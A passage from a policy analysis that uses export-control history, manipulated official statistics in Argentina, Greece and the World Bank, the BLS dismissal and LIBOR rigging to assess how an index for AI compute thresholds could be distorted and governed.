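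Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, and the government had ten days to object. Whenever the President changed the limit, he had to report to Congress on whether other countries could supply comparable computers, all the potential military uses of machines between the old limit and the new one, and how those uses would affect national security.

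The act also imposed a waiting period before a new notification level could take effect. The level that the President announced in August 2000 took effect about 180 days later, and the one announced in January 2001 took effect after 60 days. But the President could raise the licence limit itself at once. The bureau also skipped public comment on its 1999 rule, under an exception for military and foreign affairs.

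The increases had become routine by the time of that 1999 rule. In it, the government promised to review the tier 2 limit six months later and said it already expected to set the new limit between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS. The March 2000 rule set it at 33,000.

GAO told Congress in 2000 that it could not assess the 1999 limits. The government had justified them by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that no law or regulation defined.

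### The case against the 28,000 limit

The August 2000 report to Congress based the new limit on information from industry about processors due within six months. One of these processors would go into a 26,000 MTOPS computer, so the government set the limit slightly above that, at 28,000.

GAO found large gaps in the justification. A 1998 government study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report covered only 22. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one, the range Congress most needed to know about. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for an independent review and had used three of the study's ten categories.

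The other gap was clustering, in which a buyer links many small computers to work on one problem. Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from parts anyone could buy. GAO therefore called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective. It recommended that a panel of experts examine alternatives and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, could take part.

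The Energy Department agreed. The Commerce and Defense Departments accepted most of the findings but said a panel was unnecessary because they were already studying the question. When GAO asked for documents showing this, neither department produced any.

### The letter from industry

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, sent a letter asking for a higher limit. In its report to Congress that December, the government predicted that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available from ten named companies by early 2002.

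GAO checked this by contacting the companies, without the legal powers of a compulsory industry survey. By May 2002, only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a machine. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to. A market research firm told GAO that no company had shipped one in the first quarter of 2002.

Unisys, the only firm with the product, also helped lead the coalition that asked for the change. Its director of government affairs was one of the two co-chairmen. This doesn't prove that anyone misled the government, and Unisys at least was telling the truth about its own product.

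The Commerce Department could have used the procedure in its regulations to assess foreign availability itself. Officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for an assessment. The old limit cost the industry little. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one, including six for China.

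Commerce replied that its review had been thorough and that the letter was not the only reason for it. It said most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, wanted to drop computers from their list altogether. GAO answered that the officials who prepared the report had confirmed that the letter prompted the formal change. The State Department accepted that the analysis had shortcomings but still thought the conclusion was right, because clusters had made these computers impossible to control.

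GAO was right about the procedure, because the government's forecast was wrong and anyone could have checked it with ten phone calls. The government had a better case on the substance, and Commerce quoted GAO's own 2000 report to make it. If clusters of 70,000 MTOPS had already made the controls ineffective, it is hard to see why a limit of 85,000 was worth defending. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run, and cited an October 2001 Defense Department study that found they did not match purpose-built machines. A national laboratory had estimated in 2000 that clusters reached at best about a third of the performance of the best parallel computers, but a determined weapons programme could probably accept that handicap.

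The government also acted alone. The Wassenaar limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, so for a time American firms could sell machines that their foreign competitors needed a licence to export. Any country that kept its own index for an AI threshold would face a similar problem, except that foreign firms would have the advantage.

### How the measure aged

The Commerce Department adopted MTOPS in 1991. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives judged that it still worked for a single computing element but that a system's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They advised re-examining any measure every two years. By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory.

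The government kept using MTOPS, which Congress had written into the 1998 act. The Commerce Department argued to GAO that only a change in the law could replace it. This was part of why the American delegation opposed a European proposal to drop the measure. According to the State Department, agencies and industry had by then been looking for alternatives for over 15 years. The department expected a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed to favour some vendors over others.

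The government adopted a measure of that kind in 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second), adds up the peak floating-point speed of each processor after multiplying it by a weight:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

R is a processor's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others, so a vector processor counts three times as much as another processor with the same peak speed. The weights reflect a judgment about which computers matter for weapons work, and they are as debatable as the weights Scher gave his capability levels. The explanations did not improve under the new measure either. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had still not given Congress everything the 1998 act required.

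### Proposals for an index

People proposed indexing computer export limits long before anyone proposed it for AI. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested an index of performance levels. The appendix did not represent the views of the report's main panel.

GAO collected two more detailed versions in 2000. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratory, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days every six months to determine which American processors had entered mass production. The limit would be a multiple of the performance of one such processor. A company would have to show that its product was ordinary by selling, say, 100 or 500 units at home before exporting it freely.

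The other version would have used the Top 500, a ranking of the world's most powerful computers that the universities of Tennessee and Mannheim had updated twice a year since 1993. A computer would have needed a licence if it was fast enough to make the list, or to reach a chosen rank on it. This arrangement comes closest to the index keepers considered for AI, with an academic body outside government using a public test that others could repeat. Supporters also expected a limit based on the list to change less abruptly than a limit that followed one or two new chips.

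The objections also apply to AI. Experts doubted that sales data would be reliable. A government official said that a sales-based limit would have nothing to do with national security. Industry representatives thought firms would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers would find ways around whichever one the government chose. GAO found that nobody had fully assessed whether either idea would work.

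### Chips and model weights

The industry representatives were right about designers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded both a processing performance of 4,800 (trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation) and a connection speed between chips of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then sold China a version of the A100 with the same processing performance and a slower connection. A year later the department dropped the connection limit, kept the processing limit, and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. One product made the connection limit obsolete within a year, faster than MTOPS became outdated.

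In January 2025 the department published the AI Diffusion rule. Among other things, it required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. As developers released stronger open models, the effective limit would have risen without another decision by the department. This kind of automatic trigger was based on the same reasoning as the export limits of the 1990s, that there is little point in controlling what everybody can already get.

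The rule also shows how regulated companies can end up controlling an index. A single company could have raised the limit for all the others by publishing a very large open model. The department would also have had to decide which open model was the most powerful, despite the problems with benchmarks and undisclosed compute. It never had to, because it announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule.

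The limits on chips remained in force after it ended. In January 2026 the department began to consider some chips above the 2023 limits case by case for China, if they stayed under another ceiling on processing performance and memory bandwidth. So the government still revises technical limits by decision, in response to particular products.

### Raising a limit and lowering one

The main reason for caution in applying this record to AI is that all seven increases between 1993 and 2002 went in the direction the industry wanted, while an efficiency index would lower a threshold.

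Computer makers gained when the government believed that faster machines were about to arrive, and their forecast for 2002 was too optimistic. AI developers under a falling threshold would have the opposite incentive, because they would gain if the index's keeper believed that algorithms were improving slowly. They would have reason to keep quiet about efficient training methods or to overstate the compute their models used. These errors would be harder to expose, because GAO could check whether a 32-processor machine was on sale, while an auditor of an efficiency index would need compute figures that only the developer may have.

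Raising a limit also reduces work. The Commerce Department had fewer licences to process after 1996, and no company had to prepare for new duties, so the President could act immediately. Lowering an AI threshold would require advance notice and more staff, and the newly covered companies would have good reason to oppose it. The quick rise from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS is therefore poor evidence that a legislature or regulator would lower an AI threshold as quickly.

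Export officials treated a computer's wide availability as a reason to stop controlling it. An AI threshold that fell with an efficiency index would instead extend the law to everyone who could now build an equally capable model.

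## How have governments bent official statistics?

An index is supposed to reduce discretion in decisions like the President's choice of an export limit, because somebody measures the number instead of choosing it. But governments have pressured the people who do the measuring. In Argentina and Greece and at the World Bank, officials published wrong numbers or punished the person who published the right ones. In the United States, the President fired the head of the statistics bureau over a jobs report, although nobody has produced evidence that the report was wrong.

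### Argentina

Argentina's inflation rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. According to slides by the economist Alberto Cavallo (*Real Time Inflation Measurement*, 2021), the government tried to identify the shops whose prices the statisticians sampled. With that list, it could have pressed those shops to hold prices down, which would have lowered the index without changing the calculation.

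In January 2007 Argentina's government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

Cavallo tested the official figures in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software copied prices from the website of the largest supermarket in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and of a smaller one in Venezuela. The average retailer had about 20,750 products. For each category of goods he took the geometric mean of the daily price changes, and chained these into a category index. He then combined the categories using the government's own weights:

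S = Σ (wⱼ ÷ W) × Iⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the price index for category j, wⱼ is the category's weight in the official consumer price index, and W is the sum of the weights of the categories he could cover. He had no category data for Venezuela, so he averaged all the products there without weights. He compared the result with the official index for the same groups of goods.

The other four countries served as a check on the method. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% based on online prices and 3.19% in the official figures. In Venezuela, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. In Argentina, it was 20.14% online and 8.38% officially, a gap six times as large as Venezuela's. Over the whole period, online prices in Argentina more than doubled, while the official index rose 35%.

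Cavallo looked for innocent explanations for the gap between online and official inflation, but none of them accounted for it. He repeated the comparison with a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, and then with only the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. He also rebuilt the official basket of basic foods, whose exact contents INDEC had published. Its price rose 91% in the online data and 31% in the official data.

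Cavallo found that the simplest way to reproduce Argentina's official inflation series was to take one third of the inflation he observed online each day. The official rate rose and fell with the online rate but stayed much lower. He had no access to INDEC's records, but he infers from this pattern that somebody probably altered the totals, which only a handful of people saw at the end of the process, rather than thousands of individual prices.

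A false price index also distorts other statistics. Calculated with unofficial food prices, Argentina's extreme poverty rate was 6.69% in early 2011, against an official 2.5%. To calculate economic growth, the government used a higher inflation rate than its consumer price index showed, apparently because the index would have implied growth above 10% for several years. Outsiders could see that the two official measures of inflation moved together until 2006 and then diverged.

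Some economists thought the government wanted to pay less interest on inflation-linked bonds or share less tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials meant to hide a temporary rise in inflation in 2007 and then found it harder each year to admit what they had done.

The government also tried to stop others from publishing price estimates. It said that private estimates used small, unrepresentative samples, and in February 2011 it sent several economists letters fining them heavily and threatening them with jail if they kept publishing. Most stopped. Seven provinces, which depend on federal money, announced that they would no longer publish their own price indexes. Cavallo was collecting prices remotely from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the government couldn't interfere with his data.

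International pressure worked slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to supply accurate data, found Argentina in breach of that rule in July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover of INDEC. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) formally censured Argentina over its inflation and growth figures. It was the first censure of any member, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*, and could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights.

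President Cristina Fernández denied any wrongdoing, as MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013) reported, and the economy minister accused the IMF of a "double standard". He promised a new index by the end of the year, but in December the IMF found that Argentina still hadn't adopted the measures it had called for. An election brought in a new president in December 2015, and the IMF (2016) lifted the censure the following November, praising how quickly the new authorities had improved the data.

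### Greece

The Greek government told the European Commission in spring 2009 that its deficit for the year would be 3.7% of GDP. After an election that October, the new government put it at 12.5%. In January 2010 a Commission report on Greek statistics described deliberate misreporting and political interference. The deficit estimate rose to 13.6% in April 2010. Lenders lost confidence, and this grew into a debt crisis for the whole euro area.

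Greece then replaced its discredited statistical service with a more independent agency, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist from the IMF, became its first president in August 2010. In November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP. Part of the rise came from a technical decision, required by European accounting rules, to count loss-making public enterprises as part of the government.

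The European Union and Greek governments accepted the new deficit figures, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025). But Greek prosecutors began investigating Georgiou in 2011 and later charged him with inflating the deficit. His opponents said the inflated figures had led to the harsh terms of the international loans.

Prosecutors also accused Georgiou of breaching his duty by publishing the figures without a vote by the agency's board. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, but he was convicted at a second trial in 2017 and received a suspended two-year sentence. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018, as the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) recounts.

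Georgiou also faced slander cases. The association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that "simple slander" in Greek law covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. In 2017 a court ordered Georgiou to pay damages and publish much of the judgment as a public apology. The Supreme Court annulled an appeal ruling in that case in May 2023, according to the association's magazine, Amstat News (2023).

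The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied Andreas Georgiou, its former chief statistician, a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. In August 2025 the International Statistical Institute (ISI) welcomed the Greek Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case. The court annulled the conviction in 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* reported on 14 September.

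According to a Greek newspaper column, *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* ("End of a judicial nightmare"), the court reasoned that Georgiou had been right not to hold a vote because the European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical authority solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. The column is openly partisan about who was to blame for the prosecution, but the ISI had relied on the same rule a year earlier.

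The prosecution did not change the deficit figure, but it would have affected anyone considering the same job, who could see that publishing a correct number might lead to fifteen years in court. The dispute over the vote also matters for an efficiency index. If a board has to approve each value, a government can change the value by choosing the board's members, whereas if one person decides, a prosecutor or minister knows whom to pursue.

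### The World Bank

No single government controls an international body, so it might seem safer than a national one. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a lot about their rankings and sometimes changed laws to improve them.

In 2017, a draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital and needed China's support, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their ranking. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank later hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had tried different ways of calculating China's score, including adding Hong Kong's results. They eventually changed the data on three topics (starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying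 taxes), and China stayed at 78th.

WilmerHale found the pressure came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, disputed the findings about her. In October 2021 the IMF's board said the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job.

In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country replaced Jordan as the most improved. Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice. Someone also moved Azerbaijan down to 34th, when the correct data would have put it 28th.

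No outsider had worked this out from the published numbers. The rankings depended on questionnaires that local lawyers and accountants filled in, and on the staff's judgement in scoring the answers. Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the altered ranking for China appeared. The Bank paused the report that August and discontinued it on 16 September 2021. WilmerHale said that fear of retaliation had kept staff from speaking up.

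The Bank needed money from one of the governments involved and earned fees from another, and that was enough for its managers to bend the figures, even though the governments didn't control it. An international organization that kept an efficiency index would have the same weakness if it depended on contributions from the countries where the largest AI developers are based.

### The United States

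The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the monthly jobs report and the consumer price index. It is part of the Department of Labor but works without direction from it, and career civil servants produce the numbers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* reports that 86 senators voted to confirm McEntarfer as the Bureau's commissioner for a four-year term starting in January 2024.

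On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He said the numbers were "rigged" and that she had "faked" them, but no one produced evidence that the Bureau had manipulated them. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* notes that the revision was large by historical standards but that the Bureau routinely revises figures as more employers answer its survey.

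The cut of 258,000 was about 0.16% of the roughly 159 million jobs the survey covers. It looked enormous because people judge the economy by the monthly change, and the revision removed most of the change for two months. An efficiency index would have much larger revisions, which would soon give a politician who wanted to accuse the keeper of rigging it an opportunity to do so. For example, correcting the annual rate from 6x to 5x would raise the threshold by 44% after two years.

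Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau, to replace McEntarfer. The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 amid criticism of his qualifications and opposition from some Republican senators. Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the Bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

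The Senate confirmed Matsumoto as BLS commissioner by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Reuters). The vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Hours earlier, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

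There are good reasons to think the Bureau's numbers remained free of manipulation. Mutikani found no evidence of it and noted that the Bureau had reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and a jump in inflation. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the Bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, welcomed Matsumoto's appointment.

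The dismissal still showed that a commissioner's fixed term gave little protection in practice. Groshen also worries that the administration will move statisticians into a new class of federal employees who are easier to fire.

The Bureau has meanwhile lost much of its capacity. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It had shrunk the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 kept it from collecting the October unemployment rate, the first time in its history that this had happened. The administration had disbanded outside advisory boards before it fired McEntarfer. Budgets had been too small under both parties, so not all of this was due to political pressure. An index keeper with too few staff would make more errors whatever the cause.

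### Which method would do the most damage?

| Method | Example | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the staff | INDEC in 2007, the US commissioner in 2025 | News reports, immediately |
| Change the data or formula | China's *Doing Business* rank | Staff complaints, more than two and a half years later |
| Delay or stop a release | Argentina's promised new price index | The missing numbers |
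| Punish people for their estimates | Argentine economists, Georgiou | Official letters and court records |

The greatest threat to an efficiency index is a change to the data or the formula. Few people could recompute the index, and many possible changes would be defensible. Scher got either 16x or 57x a year from the same model data, depending on how he summarised the capability levels. A keeper under pressure could switch between such methods and publish a reasonable technical explanation without breaking any law.

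If the keeper of the index used Argentina's method, a large distortion could go unnoticed. Suppose the true rate of progress is 6x a year and the keeper reports a third of it on a logarithmic scale, which is 6^(1/3), or about 1.8x a year. After two years the index would stand at 3.3 instead of 36, and a threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 3.0 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.8 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would then fall outside the law when it should be covered.

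Anyone who went shopping in Argentina could see that the official inflation rate was too low. An understated rate of AI progress would be harder to expose. If a government reported a rate of 1.8x, the figure would fall within Epoch AI's range of 1.5x to 64x for pre-training progress, so a critic could honestly call it unlikely but not false.

Replacing the staff would come a close second, because it is often the first step towards changing the numbers, as it was at INDEC. It would be easier at an AI efficiency index than at a large statistical office. INDEC had many people collecting prices, while five people wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper. A new director and two analysts could be enough to change how the index works. But a government can't replace people secretly, so the press and the legislature would at least have a chance to object.

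A delay would do less harm per month, though the damage would grow. If algorithmic progress runs at 6x a year, a value that arrived six months late would leave the threshold about 2.4 times too high. The US shutdown shows that delays can be unintentional. A government that disliked a coming value could also delay it by ordering another review of the method.

A government that wanted to distort an index of algorithmic progress might hardly need to threaten or fine people who publish rival estimates. Argentina had to threaten economists because many of them could collect prices, and so could provincial governments. Only a few groups estimate algorithmic progress, and they depend on what developers disclose about training compute. If developers stopped disclosing it, the independent estimates would get worse.

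### Independent estimates as a check

Cavallo's work is the best model for an outside check on an efficiency index, but he had advantages that such a check lacks. He could collect prices himself from websites the government did not control, he knew the official weights, and he published from a university in another country. Above all, he had first shown that his method reproduced the official figures in places where people trusted them, such as Chile. Without that evidence, the Argentine government could have blamed the gap between his figures and its own on his use of supermarket websites.

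An outside group checking an efficiency index would have public benchmark scores, but it would have to guess how much compute many models used. It would also lack a comparison like Chile, because no country yet publishes an official index that everybody trusts.

Open models could partly fill that gap. Some developers publish how they trained their open models, so the keeper could release a separate index for those models that outsiders could recompute exactly. A match would give outsiders some reason to trust the keeper's method, though they still could not check the compute figures for closed models. A difference between the two indexes would not prove manipulation, since closed developers may really be improving faster. But if that difference changed just after the keeper changed its staff or formula, the change would be worth investigating.

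Other figures could help, as the growth statistics did in Argentina. If the official index showed almost no progress while the price of running models of a given ability kept falling quickly, the keeper would have to explain why. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins could account for part of the fall, so the mismatch would be a warning sign but not a conclusive test.

An independent estimate also needs someone to keep paying for it. Cavallo's public site, Inflación Verdadera ("True Inflation"), switched in 2012 to an index from PriceStats, a private company that had grown out of the same research. It stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018, after the official figures had become credible again. A check on an efficiency index would have to run for as long as the threshold depended on that index, including years when nobody suspected manipulation.

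## What goes wrong when the measured firms supply the numbers?

AI developers, like governments, could distort an efficiency index, because they hold the compute figures and have a stake in the result. Banks were in the same position with the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an average interest rate calculated from their own daily estimates. Their trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran it. Lenders used it to set payments on mortgages, business loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a price or rate. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, LIBOR and its euro counterpart were by far the most common reference rates in a market of interest rate derivatives with a face value of about $554 trillion in 2011.

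### How one bank could move an average

Every day each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. A bank didn't need to have borrowed anything, so its answer was a judgement. Until February 2011 the US dollar panel had 16 banks. The data company Thomson Reuters sorted their answers, dropped the highest four and the lowest four, and averaged the other eight. This trimmed average was meant to stop an extreme answer from distorting the result.

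If 16 banks submit rates of 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%, the calculation drops the four lowest and the four highest, and the average of the remaining eight is 5.075%.

If the bank at 5.10% submits 5.00% instead, its answer is among the lowest four and the calculation drops it. The bank at 5.03% then takes its place in the middle group, and the average falls by (5.10 − 5.03) ÷ 8, or 0.00875 percentage points, to about 5.066%. An answer of 4.00% would have had the same effect. Trimming therefore limits how far one bank can move the average but doesn't stop it. It works less well against several banks at once. If the four banks at 5.08% to 5.11% all submitted 5.00%, the average would fall to 5.035%.

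Barclays' traders understood this. In March 2006 one asked for a very low three-month rate and added "preferably we get kicked out", meaning out of the average. His desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on that day's rate. A fall of 0.00875 percentage points on that sum is worth about $1.75 million over three months. The banks' actual answers were usually closer together than in the example, so the real effect was probably smaller.

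An efficiency index could be much more sensitive to one false report than LIBOR was if, like Scher's, it followed only the models trained with the least compute. Suppose a capability level once took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, and three newer models have reached it with 2, 5 and 8 × 10²⁴, so the index is 50. If the developer of the model that used 2 × 10²⁴ reports 8 × 10²⁴ instead, the lowest figure becomes 5 × 10²⁴ and the index drops to 20. A compute threshold based on the index would then be 2.5 times higher. Trimming the extreme reports wouldn't help much, because Scher found at most two models setting the trend at the highest levels.

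### What the regulators found

The FSA counted at least 173 requests from Barclays' traders for particular US dollar submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of them with what the bank then submitted. About 70% of the submissions matched the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. One employee who made submissions admitted moving them by one or two hundredths of a percentage point, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he gave.

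AI developers could use the same excuse. Two accepted ways of calculating training compute can give results that differ by a factor of two, so a developer could pick the more convenient one and defend it honestly.

Barclays misreported its rates to protect its reputation as well as to increase trading profits. During the financial crisis, journalists treated a high submission as a sign that a bank was in trouble, so from September 2007 managers told staff to submit lower rates. Barclays believed other banks were already submitting rates that were too low. Publishing each bank's submission every day didn't prevent the misconduct, and it gave the banks a reason to submit rates that made them look healthy.

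Barclays had no specific controls on its LIBOR submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department failed on three occasions to deal with concerns staff raised about them. The regulator, the FSA, also missed the problem. FSA auditors reviewing its record found that it had narrowed its attention because neither contributing to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity, and that it should have considered the likelihood of artificially low submissions.

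In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million. The FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* reports that the bank also agreed to pay $200 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and $160 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. By February 2013 the FSA and the US commission had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion.

The government asked Martin Wheatley, who was about to lead a new financial regulator, how to repair LIBOR. The Wheatley Review (2012) called for regulation, a new administrator to replace the trade association, and evidence of real transactions behind each submission. It also recommended adding more banks to the panel, compelling them to join if necessary, according to Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012). Wheatley wanted the administrator to be a private organisation, according to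 Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2012).

NYSE Euronext, which ran stock and futures exchanges, won the tender, according to CLMR's *IOSCO publishes Principles for Financial Benchmarks*. It was not a bank on the panel, but interest rate futures traded on its London exchange. So it had a commercial interest in such rates being widely used, though less obviously in whether they were high or low.

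The reforms didn't save LIBOR. Banks stopped submitting estimates for US dollar LIBOR in June 2023, and American contracts moved mainly to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans.

### The IOSCO principles

After the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial market regulators, published *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), which makes 19 recommendations to benchmark administrators. The principles exclude official statistics used for public policy, such as consumer price indexes, so they would not formally cover an official efficiency index. But such an index would depend on a few firms with a stake in the result, which makes it more like LIBOR than like a price index based on thousands of shops.

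IOSCO wants one administrator to be responsible for the whole benchmark, even when contractors do part of the work. If an AI safety institute gathered the compute figures and a university calculated the index, one of them would still have to answer for the published value. IOSCO also wants some form of oversight that can challenge the administrator, and it allows the firms that submit data to sit on an oversight committee when their presence balances another interest. Letting them vote seems risky for an efficiency index, since they would be approving the measure that decides whether the law covers them.

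Administrators should disclose material conflicts of interest, control the exchange of information between staff and outsiders, and make sure that nobody's pay depends on the level of the benchmark. The pay rule is easy to apply to salaries, but an analyst at the index keeper who owned shares in a developer would break its spirit.

The hierarchy of data is harder to transfer. IOSCO puts completed transactions first, then firm offers, then other market information and expert judgement, and asks the administrator to explain how much judgement went into each value. Nobody trades training runs in an open market. The nearest equivalent is a cloud company's bill for chip time, which comes from a separate firm with its own records. A keeper could rank its evidence like this:

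1. Chip and running-time records that match an outside bill
2. A developer's own calculation, with the underlying logs
3. An outsider's estimate from published details of the model
4. Expert judgement

The index's keeper could then publish the share of the index that rests on each rank of evidence. Many large training runs might never reach the top rank, because a developer that trains in its own data centre receives no bill.

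IOSCO also recommends a code of conduct for firms that submit data, and says the administrator should use only data from firms that follow it. A code for developers could require them to have a named person approve each figure, count operations by a common method, and submit a figure for every run above a set size. The last requirement matters because IOSCO treats voluntary or selective submission as a source of manipulation. But excluding firms that refuse the code would be a poor penalty, because it would remove their models from the data and could move the index. Instead, the law would have to require them to submit.

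Audits should be more frequent for larger and more complex administrators, and outside auditors should do them where conflicts of interest are serious. Administrators should generally keep their records for five years, but they should keep those for an efficiency index longer, because every value is compared with the base date and an error in an early figure affects all the later ones.

Finally, IOSCO wants a written plan for the end of a benchmark, and contracts that name a fallback. Suppose algorithms improve 6x a year and the index stops after two years. A threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would by then have fallen to 2.8 × 10²⁴. If the law restored the original number, the threshold would jump 36-fold. Developers would gain from that jump, so they would have a reason to withhold the data the keeper needs. Freezing the threshold at its last value would remove that incentive, but a year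 later the threshold would be six times too high.

### Which way would developers push?

A developer whose next model is near the threshold has the clearest reason to want the measured rate of progress to be slow, because a fast rate would bring that model under the law.

For the largest developers the legal effect is weaker. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is already above a 10²⁶ threshold, so its developer has the same duties whether the index is 1 or 36. If a high index lowers the threshold, smaller rivals must pay for compliance too. That gives a large developer some reason to welcome a high index, although no one has shown that a developer has acted on this incentive. A company raising money might also want to report fast progress, because investors may take it as a sign of technical skill.

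Other motives are harder to classify. One developer may keep its figures secret so that competitors don't learn how efficient it is. Another that wants AI development to slow down may prefer a low threshold on principle.

These pressures won't necessarily cancel out. At Barclays, traders asked for high rates on some days and low rates on others, while managers worried about the press wanted low ones. The errors depended on who had the most to gain that day. In an AI index, the developer with the strongest reason to distort a figure might also be the one whose model determines the trend.

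### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded Goodhart's law into its popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control, and this fits compute thresholds well. The thresholds assume that models of a given ability need roughly a given amount of training compute, but a legal duty gives developers one more reason to reach the same ability with less. The index partly corrects for this, because its keeper measures the relationship between compute and ability again at each update. But the index itself relies on benchmark scores to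 measure ability, and the scores become a worse guide to real ability when developers train towards the tests.

The index would probably add little to the pressure to inflate scores on popular benchmarks, since developers already want high scores to attract customers. The effect would be larger at the highest capability levels, where a single result could change which developers the law covers. Inflated scores would lower the threshold, so the regulator would spend time on models that are less capable than they seem. Overstated compute would raise the threshold, so some capable models would fall below it, which is the worse mistake if the aim is to prevent serious harm.

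The main problem with LIBOR was that people with money at stake chose the numbers, so it is a poor example of Goodhart's law. Records of real loans fixed this, but better statistics wouldn't have.

### Anthropic's index of its own work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is a good current example of a developer measuring itself. It measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by its model Claude. It doesn't measure the compute needed for a given ability, so it couldn't be used to set a compute threshold.

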